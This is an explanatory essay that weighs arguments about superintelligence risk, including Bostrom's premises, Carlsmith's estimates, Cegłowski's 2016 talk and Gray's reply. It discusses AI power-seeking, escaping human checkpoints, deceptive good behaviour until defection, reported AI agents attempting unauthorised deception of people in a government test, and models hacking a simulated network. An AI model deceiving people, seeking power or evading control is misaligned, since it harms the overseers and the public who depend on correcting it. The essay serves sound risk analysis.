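# Should warnings about superintelligence be taken seriously? The arguments, the analogies and the tone of the debate

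## The argument in dispute, and what counts as evidence about it

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For decades some philosophers and computer scientists have warned that such a system could end human civilisation. Others reply that the reasoning is weak, or that the people who offer it deserve no special trust. The danger at issue is an existential risk, meaning human extinction or any other permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the worry concerns misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that differ from those its developers intended. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from the danger that people will use AI to make weapons such as new pathogens, which requires no superintelligence.

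No public system in late 2026 fits the definition of superintelligence, but the best ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some long-standing open problems in mathematics. They still fail at plenty of ordinary paid work.

### Five premises

The argument is older than any of this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the book that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked in a much-read 2016 talk. Reduced to its parts, it runs:

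1. Machines can exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. Ability does not bring good values with it (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most goals make power useful, whatever the goal is (instrumental convergence).
4. AI may speed its own improvement, perhaps very sharply (an intelligence explosion).
5. People may lose control of a misaligned system before they correct the fault.

If all five premises hold, building superintelligence could end in catastrophe. "Could" is vague here, because some of the premises are claims about what is possible, while others matter only if they are claims about what is likely.

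Premise 1 is a claim about what is possible, and few participants now put much effort into denying it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points to limits of the human brain that computers don't share: it has to fit inside a skull, it runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible too, which people on both sides forget. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate goal could be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and planning is what gives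 a machine its power. So the thesis can be true even if there are objective moral truths, provided that a system can plan well without being moved by them. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Neither version implies anything about which goals real systems will have. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that high intelligence and particular goals might still be strongly correlated in practice.

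Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, addresses this gap by arguing that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn from human writing. He adds that an intelligence without values could not function, since it would have no way to pick out what is relevant from endless possibilities (the "frame problem"). This second claim looks too strong. A planner needs some standard of relevance, but relevance to making paperclips would be a standard. The first claim is a better objection, because it concerns the systems people actually build, and an experiment bears on it directly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave language models extra training on one narrow task, writing insecure code. The models went on to show troubling behaviour unrelated to code,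 including claims that humans should be enslaved. Learning a skill also changed the values the models expressed, much as Heylighen would expect, but for the worse. Models do absorb values, but those values seem less firmly fixed than his argument requires.

Instrumental convergence is where possibility and likelihood come apart most visibly. Bostrom's list of widely useful means includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips, he observed, might go on using resources to check and recheck its count if nothing else it cared about competed for them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three different claims under the one name:

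- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would further many of Thorstad's aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most published defences establish something closer to the first.

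Several researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. In the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, an agent moves between states of the world and attaches a value to each. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself. If we shuffle any assignment of values among the states, more of the shuffles will favour an action that keeps many states within reach than will favour shutdown. In that sense, "most" sets of values favour staying switched on. Thorstad has two good replies. First, if we replace the shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states, where the agent can count sheep for ever but never leave, the same theorem implies that most agents would enter it. Second, the shuffling only counts the values an agent might have had, without showing that training could easily have produced them. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm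 an old lady at a kerb than to help her across the road, but that doesn't mean a decent passer-by is decent only by luck.

I. J. Good, the British mathematician, introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, for what follows once a machine can design better machines. A fast takeoff is the extreme version, a jump from roughly human to far superhuman ability too quick for correction along the way. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, collects the canonical figures: minutes, hours or days in Bostrom's book, "weeks or less" in a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice among the worried. He then models a researcher choosing which idea to test next. A fraction r of the available ideas is productive. With probability β, the measure of intelligence, the researcher goes straight to the best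 one, and otherwise picks at random, so the chance of a productive choice is

π = β + (1 − β)r

As r shrinks towards zero, the advantage of one researcher over another approaches the ratio of their β values. A perfect chooser (β = 1) can therefore outperform a modest one (β = 0.1) by at most a factor of ten. This ceiling depends partly on how the model is set up, since β cannot exceed 1 and nobody knows what value human scientists have. The finding about time is sturdier. A test takes equally long whoever runs it, and in Luuk's simulations even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time in a physical domain, against 9.4 in a digital one. He grants that purely digital work avoids much of the limit. A good part of AI research is digital, so his result bears more on how fast a superintelligence could develop new physical technology than on whether one could arrive quickly.

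How much premise 4 matters depends on premise 5. Swoboda and colleagues describe the common reply that humanity will pass many checkpoints on the way, where people can decline to build the system, keep control of its resources, deny it weapons, avoid a fully automated economy, or switch it off. They doubt the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could find ways round them. This objection doesn't apply to the earlier decision about whether to build it. Carlsmith allows that smaller failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, might lead to recalls, laws and even worldwide bans, as nuclear accidents helped to shrink nuclear power in the United States. That process could break down if AI ability rises too fast, if cautious developers lose ground to reckless ones, or if a misaligned system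 behaves well until misbehaving serves its goals.

### From possible to probable

In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith attached a number to each step of his argument, which is rare in this debate.

| Premise, by 2070, given the ones above it | Carlsmith's credence |
|---|---|
| People can build, at feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% |
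| Strong incentives to build it exist | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

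The product is about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from roughly 1% to 40%. He rightly called the estimate highly unstable. The table is useful for locating disagreements. For example, a reader can fully accept orthogonality and still put the third row at 5%, which would cut the total to well under 1%.

A claim can be worth taking seriously even when it is far from probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes two senses of "plausible". In the probabilistic sense, calling an idea plausible expresses a degree of belief in it. In the modal sense, it means only that the idea has passed a first screening and merits investigation. A one in a hundred chance of losing civilisation easily merits investigation. That chance does not settle how much governments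 should spend or forbid, and Thorstad is right to ask for stronger arguments as the demands on policy grow. In 2012 Bostrom concluded only that people "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share human values or leave human interests alone. Critics cannot refute this by showing that catastrophe is unlikely, and defenders need more than its possibility to show that it will happen.

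### Inside view, outside view and the odds

There are two ways to judge a claim like this. Taking the inside view means examining the reasons for the claim and the mechanism it describes, as in the last few pages. Taking the outside view means looking at how similar claims, or similar claimants, have fared. For example, people have been predicting the end of the world for a very long time, and it has not ended.

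Carlsmith admits to two outside-view doubts about his own report. The first is that visions of the future as specific as his tend to be wrong. The second is that the people he discusses the subject with most are his friends and colleagues partly because they already share the concern.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, argues against relying on such considerations in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. The reply proposes that a useful verbal argument is more likely to work when its conclusion is true than when it is false. Mockery fails this test because it is as easy to mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Deriving a contradiction passes because it works only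 against the clown who is wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the test exact. In its odds form,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 19 that a warning is sound, a probability of 5%. Evidence three times as probable if the warning is sound multiplies those odds by three, giving 3 to 19, or about 14%. Evidence equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of one and leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it is. Repetition also adds little, since ten people passing on the same argument provide roughly one piece of evidence.

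One test of any remark in this dispute is whether it would be as easy to make if its conclusion were false. "These people sound like a doomsday cult" does poorly on this test, because people who had correctly seen a danger to everyone alive would also talk about the end of the world, form close groups and urge others to join them. The same test applies to sceptics' better evidence. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving moral reasons. This is fair evidence that the model understands human values. It is much weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would act, because a system that understood those values but did not share them could give the same answer.

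The outside view is still useful, mainly for setting the prior odds, where the record of similar predictions is often the best guide available. MIRI's reply imagines the crop scientist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Someone relying on the outside view would have dismissed him. For every Borlaug there must be many people who had equally grand expectations and did not meet them, so a stranger would have reasoned well in giving him long odds. But it would have been a mistake to keep the same odds after examining his wheat. The reply similarly argues that once a listener has heard a person's arguments, it matters much less whether the person looks like a crank. That holds to the extent that the listener can judge the arguments, and on a technical subject many cannot.

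### What an analogy can carry

Much of the debate relies on analogies. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, even if the elements have little in common. An argument by analogy compares a familiar case, called the source, with an unfamiliar one, called the target. The reasoning is that the source resembles the target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target probably or possibly has that feature too.

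Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, gave the classic modern account of argument by analogy in 1966. In terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, the features of the two cases fall into a positive analogy (known likenesses), a negative analogy (known differences) and a neutral analogy (features of the source not yet confirmed or ruled out in the target). The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy, so counting likenesses settles little.

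When superintelligence and humans are compared to humans and chimpanzees, the positive analogy is a gap in the ability to plan and learn. The negative analogy includes a difference that Carlsmith stresses, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI they build. The neutral analogy includes the question in dispute, whether the weaker party ends up at the mercy of the stronger.

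Hesse set three conditions on a sound argument from analogy. The likenesses must include observable ones, the features within the source must be causally connected, and no essential part of that connection may be missing from the target. Critics have found all three too strict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mathematicians use analogies that involve no observable likeness or cause. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that pointed metal would attract it too, although no known cause linked the twelve to the thirteenth. The causal condition is still worth applying to the chimpanzee case. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, Carlsmith points out, but have never controlled what happens to them, so raw intelligence may not be what gave humans control over chimpanzees.

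No one has found a general rule that separates good analogies from bad ones. The simple rule that more similarities mean more support fails. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody concludes from this that congruent line segments do too. The similarities have to be relevant, and whether they are depends on facts about the particular things being compared.

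A single source case can still prove that something is possible, as the human brain proves that matter can be arranged to think. But one case cannot establish a probability. Anyone who searches natural history for a species that came to dominate another will find one whether such takeovers are common or rare, so finding one has a likelihood ratio near one and provides little evidence of how common they are. Estimating a frequency for AI requires a reference class, which is a set of past cases gathered without regard to how they turned out, and a reason to think that AI belongs in it.

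People also use analogies without intending to infer anything from them. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* distinguishes three functions of an analogy: the didactic function of giving a simple and evocative image of something complex, the heuristic function of suggesting a new property, and the argumentative function of supporting belief in such a property. A vivid image can help a reader understand the warning without giving any reason to believe it.

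### Three things called tone

Complaints about tone are common throughout the dispute, and they concern at least three separate things: the speaker's confidence, the speaker's manner towards opponents (patient, mocking or contemptuous), and the mood of the content, which can be grim even when the speaker is calm and courteous. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a very confident title and a terrible subject. Carlsmith's subject is just as terrible, but he puts the chance at about 5% and warns readers not to put much weight on the number.

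A speaker's confidence can be evidence for a claim if their earlier confident forecasts have usually come true, but without such a record it is weak evidence. Manner is mostly evidence about the speaker. Someone who sneers at every objection may be slow to notice a good one, so their argument should be checked more carefully, but the sneering is no reason to think it false. Emotional tone is the hardest to interpret. An accurate report of a threat to everyone alive would be frightening, so being frightening is not evidence against a report. It is not evidence for the report either, because alarming claims tend to spread further than dull ones, and people will hear many of them whether or not they are true.

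## A 2016 talk against superintelligence fears, and the reply on substance

Maciej Cegłowski gave his talk at a web conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016 and put the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". In January 2017 MIRI published a point-by-point answer by Matthew Gray. In June 2026 the website Boing Boing recommended the talk in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) and repeated its most famous argument, about Stephen Hawking's cat.

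About half the talk concerns the kind of people who believe in the danger. The other half is eleven arguments that the danger isn't real, and whether those arguments are right doesn't depend on what the believers are like.

Cegłowski begins fairly, by setting out Bostrom's case as six premises. Thinking minds exist. The brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what it does. Minds far more intelligent than ours are possible. Computers can still become much smaller and faster. An artificial mind would work at electronic speed. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself. All six concern ability and speed, and the question of values comes up only afterwards. He then tells a story about researchers who leave a joke-telling robot to improve itself over a weekend and die laughing when they return. He admits the story is a caricature, meant to "vaccinate" the audience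 against Bostrom's argument. The joke is good, but it isn't evidence against the argument, because one could tell it just as easily about a sound one.

Gray praises the summary but corrects it on one point. Bostrom said that self-improvement, where feasible, would be a useful step towards many goals, not that every general intelligence will want to improve itself. Thorstad later found the same gap in much of the literature between what would help an agent and what the agent would actually pursue. Gray's correction makes Bostrom's claim easier to defend, but deriving a disaster from it then takes more argument.

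One of the eleven arguments, that "intelligence" is too vague a term to support the case for fearing superintelligence, came up again in a 2026 dispute between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander. The other ten are more specific.

### Two cats, some emus and a company network

Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was brilliant but almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking can study feline behaviour for as long as he likes, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, he can't make it. Cegłowski compares Hawking and his cat to a superintelligence on a server and the human race. The conclusion carries over only if words are as useless for influencing people as they are for influencing a cat.

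Gray points out that an internet connection is enough for an AI to trade shares, hire staff, telephone people, rent computers and copy its own code. An AI that needed a cat put in a carrier could pay someone to do it, and so could Hawking. The example is convincing only because it leaves out everyone except Hawking and the cat.

Cegłowski adds that a mind far above ours might understand us no better than we understand cats. That was a reasonable guess in 2016, but the systems that arrived later learned largely from human writing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the AI company uses its own Claude models, lists explaining jokes and grasping what other people think among the skills that AI once lacked and later acquired. In August 2026 the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) reported that AI agents had tried, without permission, to deceive real people in organisations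 during a British government test. Those attempts need not have succeeded, but they suggest that the agents understood people better than we understand cats.

In the next version the genius is Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly. Einstein could grab the cat, but then he would be relying on strength, and the cat might do rather well. The analogy assumes that intelligence adds nothing once persuasion has failed, which isn't true even with cats. Gray answers that Einstein could train the cat with rewards, given enough time. He also remarks that designing and aiming a rifle are both mental tasks, so force and intelligence are harder to separate than they seem in the example. Even a cat that wins the scuffle still lives where its owner decided it would live, eats what its owner buys, and has kittens only if its owner allows it.

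The emu analogy is stronger, because armed people really did lose. In the 1930s the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were troubling farmers, and the birds scattered and survived. For the analogy to hold in a conflict with a superintelligence, humanity, as the weaker side, must also be able to win by dispersing. Dispersing can work for one campaign, but Gray replies that the more adaptable side gains over repeated encounters. People once had little more than clubs and cats to use against rats, and now they have traps, poison and contraceptives. Researchers have also developed a gene that makes a male mosquito father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same, until there are too few females to sustain the population. Cegłowski also chose the emu knowing that it had survived, whereas hunters wiped out the great auk and the passenger pigeon without machine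 guns.

An experiment from late 2026 is relevant to all three animals. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from a security firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders planted no way in, and the models had no human help, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

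OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra on all eleven that it finished. The still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, Constantin reports. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen on its earlier networks. Only that April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the institute.

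The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses. Real systems have proved harder to hack. In tests on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that model's success rate as 39% on challenges graded Hard and zero on those graded Elite.

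So the lack of a body is not the obstacle that the example of Hawking's cat suggests. The emu example holds up better, because the emus won by reacting to the people shooting at them, and nobody on Zero Energy was reacting to anything. We would learn much more about how people would fare from a run against an alert security team.

### The paperclip poet and the idle roommate

Cegłowski thinks complex minds probably have complex motives, so he does not believe that a machine able to discuss Shakespeare would want nothing except paperclips, the stock example in this literature. He thinks such a machine would be more likely to write poems about paperclips, or argue about them online, than to destroy the world.

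Gray asks us to picture such a machine choosing between two plans, writing a poem and building a factory. It ranks them by the number of paperclips it expects from each, so it chooses the factory, however good a case a human critic could make for the poem. Gray compares the machine to a corporation that maximises its net present value, a simple goal that nonetheless produces elaborate planning. The analogy holds only in part, because corporations are full of people with other motives and must work under laws, so few of them maximise anything very single-mindedly. The comparison shows that a simple goal can govern a complex system, which is all that the orthogonality thesis requires, but not that this is likely.

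Gray has a better reply, which is that an AI could have many complex goals without caring about people. Human motives are as complex as any we know of, and people still fight wars.

Cegłowski also compares a superintelligence to his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing the video game World of Warcraft "between bong rips". The analogy holds as far as showing that great intelligence can come without any drive to gain power. But the roommate also illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which Cegłowski rejects a few paragraphs earlier. If intelligence leaves a person's goals that open, it also leaves room for harmful ones.

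Whether AI systems will be idle depends on who builds them. A company that accidentally trained a system like the idle roommate would keep training it. Gray predicted that companies would have every reason to build systems that do more kinds of work, and no comparable reason to build a perfect World of Warcraft player. That prediction has held up. Anthropic cites measurements of the longest software task a model can complete about half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. For Anthropic's best model, the figure was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that.

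His other reason has held up less well. He wrote that maximising is easier to specify than laziness, because economics and AI theory both describe agents as maximising some quantity. But developers train a language model on text, examples and rewards and then find out how it behaves, without writing down such a quantity as its goal.

### Can an AI improve AI?

Cegłowski was right about the state of the technology. He said AI was succeeding because researchers poured enormous amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, not because anyone had found an algorithm that rewrites itself, and that the networks were "fairly opaque after training". The language models of the following decade were built the same way on a far larger scale, and their makers still cannot simply read a model's goals from the numbers inside it. Gray said little in response, only that the problem deserved early work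 however distant the machines were and, in brackets, that the claim about self-improvement might not be true.

Cegłowski observed that a trained network has no part that one can adjust to make it generally better, and so he saw no way forward "short of retraining on even more data". His inference was mistaken because an AI can help with the retraining. It can write the training code, prepare the data and run the experiments for its successor without understanding its own wiring.

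The same point answers the argument from brain surgery. A surgeon can't find the part of her brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until she is the best neurosurgeon in history. The analogy to a self-improving AI holds only if the AI's abilities are also too entangled to work on separately. This seems about right for the inside of a trained network, but it is not true of the code and hardware around the network. Gray imagined an AI that found a more efficient way to do its arithmetic, patched itself and restarted, or that used its own code to build a "child".

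Anthropic has a test close to the first of these. It gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. The average speedup was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean real training runs will become fifty times faster. It is still fair to compare the models with each other and with the researcher.

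Cegłowski's last doubt about speed concerns childhood. People need many years of contact with the world before they can do much, and more intelligent animals take longer to grow up, so we might have to babysit an AI for decades. The analogy requires that a new AI, like a child, gain experience at the pace of one life. Gray replies that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations. He estimates that Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so one year of its records holds some 2,400 such careers, or roughly 50,000 years of practice.

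His other example is weaker. He guessed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played about as many training games as Lee, but it had played millions against itself. This supports both men's arguments a little. The program learned much less from each game than a person does, as Cegłowski might have expected, but it played so fast that this hardly mattered. Learning does stay slow, as it is in childhood, when it requires new physical experiments, which was Luuk's finding about time. As Anthropic puts it, no amount of intelligence can discover early what a drug does over decades of use.

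Better evidence now comes from the companies. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written no code for more than two months. By May, Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

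Research also involves choosing what to try, which may be harder than writing the code. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the models seldom improved on good decisions.

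In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the writer Cal Newport gives a more recent version of Cegłowski's doubt. He says that the best coding models struggle to consistently produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, and that he will worry about paddocks for tyrannosaurs once someone is close to cloning one. The principle is sensible, but his description of the models is out of date.

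METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, investigated Anthropic from inside and published its findings in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, judges in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires that the pace has doubled and that AI plausibly explains the doubling.

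An intelligence explosion needs more than one doubling. Suppose the first doubling of the pace takes a time T, and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the time before it. If r is less than 1, any number of doublings fits into a total of

T / (1 − r)

With T at one year, the whole series takes two years if r = 0.5 and ten if r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, growth continues without an explosion. Shortages of chips or electricity would cut any real series short. METR's estimate covers a single doubling, and we cannot infer r from that. Cotra therefore makes a conditional claim that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

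One reason to expect a larger r is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to itself. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the total gain is a little over fivefold. Even if that 90% took no time, the gain could not pass tenfold, because people would still be doing the rest at their old speed. Anthropic already has this problem, since its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. But according to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted parts of the report. The share of the work done by people has also been shrinking. Cegłowski's description of a network with nowhere to tweak is no longer an argument against self-improvement, but it is still unclear whether self-improvement will speed itself up enough to cause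 an intelligence explosion.

### A genius on an island

In the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, a brilliant professor and his fellow castaways never manage to build a boat. Cegłowski says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on an island, it would be centuries before they could make a chip. He concludes that intelligence belongs to a civilisation more than to any one mind. The analogy with a genius cut off from everybody else works only if a superintelligence would be isolated too.

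Gray thought the argument supported the opposite conclusion, because computers can share what they know more easily than people can. He suggested imagining an Einstein on every circuit board in a server room instead of one colossal Einstein. They could all start from humanity's accumulated knowledge, and adding another would only mean copying code.

An early version of this exists. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with others working in parallel. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of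 combined work, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. But people had written the scoring rules and chosen the problem, and knowing which problem to work on is harder than doing well on one with a clear score. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Part of the island argument holds up. Chip designers need factories, suppliers and electricity, and so would any number of copied Einsteins. Anthropic itself lists chip production and the power grid among the things that could hold AI back. An AI that turned against its makers would at first depend on other people to keep its machines running. That is a real weakness, though the AI could pay people for this help.

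### "We can't build anything right"

Cegłowski calls his next argument Slavic pessimism. We can't even build a secure webcam, he argues, so how could we get an AI's values right on the first attempt and keep them right while it rewrites itself? He points to Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software, where a flaw let someone drain tens of millions of dollars. The long record of faulty software shows that complex systems contain mistakes their makers have missed, and there is every reason to expect the same of a superintelligence.

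But this is an odd reason not to worry. It would be reassuring only if incompetence also kept people from making AI powerful. Cegłowski's own observation about data and opaque networks suggests that it won't, because developers can make a network more capable without knowing how it works. They may then be able to build powerful AI without being able to make it safe, which is roughly what Bostrom feared.

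Gray accepts the premise and argues that if nobody can solve ethics on the first attempt, developers shouldn't build a system that depends on it. They should instead give the first powerful AIs limited tasks, make them accept correction and shutdown, and design them to have little effect on anything else. This is sensible engineering, but it requires every leading developer to follow it, including those in a hurry.

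Recent events support the pessimist's view. The AI Security Institute spent five months on its hardest network, with expert help, and still made the setup error that gave the models a head start. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, in its first weeks of defensive use, found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software, faster than people could fix them. But AI can also make human work somewhat less shoddy. When Anthropic examined the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website, it found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of them.

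### Gray's five cruxes

Near the end of his reply Gray lists five cruxes, meaning propositions that would change his conclusion if he changed his mind about them. He would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any one of these:

1. An agent can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power.
3. Computational ability helps with self-improvement, in a feedback loop whose doubling times are closer to weeks than to years.
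4. There are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that more or less maximise the objectives people assign them.
5. Human empathy and restraint rely partly on special features of the brain, so a general problem-solver would be easier to build without empathy than with it.

Few participants in this dispute have given their opponents such a convenient list of claims to answer. Nearly ten years later, the list also lets readers check Gray's claims.

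The second and fourth cruxes have held up best. On Zero Energy, the more capable models got in and the less capable one did not, which links ability to power about as directly as a test can, though only in one domain. Incentives support part of the fourth crux, since companies now compete to sell agents that work unsupervised for hours. The other part, that these agents maximise something, is less clear and has much weaker support.

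The third contains two claims. AI does now help to improve AI, but doubling times have not fallen to "weeks", and Gray did not say what was supposed to double. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time for the length of task that models can complete at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Anthropic now puts it at about four months. For hacking tasks, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the AI Security Institute cut its estimate from eight months to 4.7. Four months is still about seventeen weeks, and most of that growth came from human researchers and more computing power rather than from AI improving itself. The trend favours Gray, though, and Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers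 working without AI. If that forecast fails badly, Gray ought to revise his position on this crux.

The first crux is the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, that an AI system can become more capable without becoming better behaved. Betley and colleagues found that training models on insecure code led them to express hostile values, which suggests that ability doesn't guarantee good conduct. Their experiment doesn't show how a far more capable system would behave.

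The fifth looks the most dated. Gray pictured engineers building a problem-solver from scratch and then deciding whether to take the trouble to add empathy. Instead, engineers trained networks on an enormous quantity of human writing, which is full of empathy and moral argument, along with a good deal of cruelty. The resulting models can reason about people's feelings, and leaving that ability out would probably have taken extra work. Whether such reasoning would restrain a system with real power is a separate question, and a sceptic who wanted to change Gray's mind could reasonably start with it.

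## Judging a warning by the people who give it

Gray's cruxes are all claims about agents, machines and brains. The second half of Cegłowski's talk is about the believers. He asks his audience to imagine that visitors in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years, so humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". After an hour of questions, their case seems airtight. But they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all the householder's experience suggests that they belong to a cult.

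Cegłowski has a personal reason for siding with experience. In his twenties he used to drive home at night through Vermont's forests, listening to Art Bell, a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was "an incredibly persuadable person", and on Idle Words he writes that AI scenarios give him the same feeling.

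He took the name for his defence from Scott Alexander's post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and thought him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and thought they were obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander decided that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so he would side with the professors of archaeology and let nobody argue him out of it.

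Alexander limits the policy in two ways that Cegłowski doesn't mention. He applies it mainly to "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about", and he is glad that some people never adopt it, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

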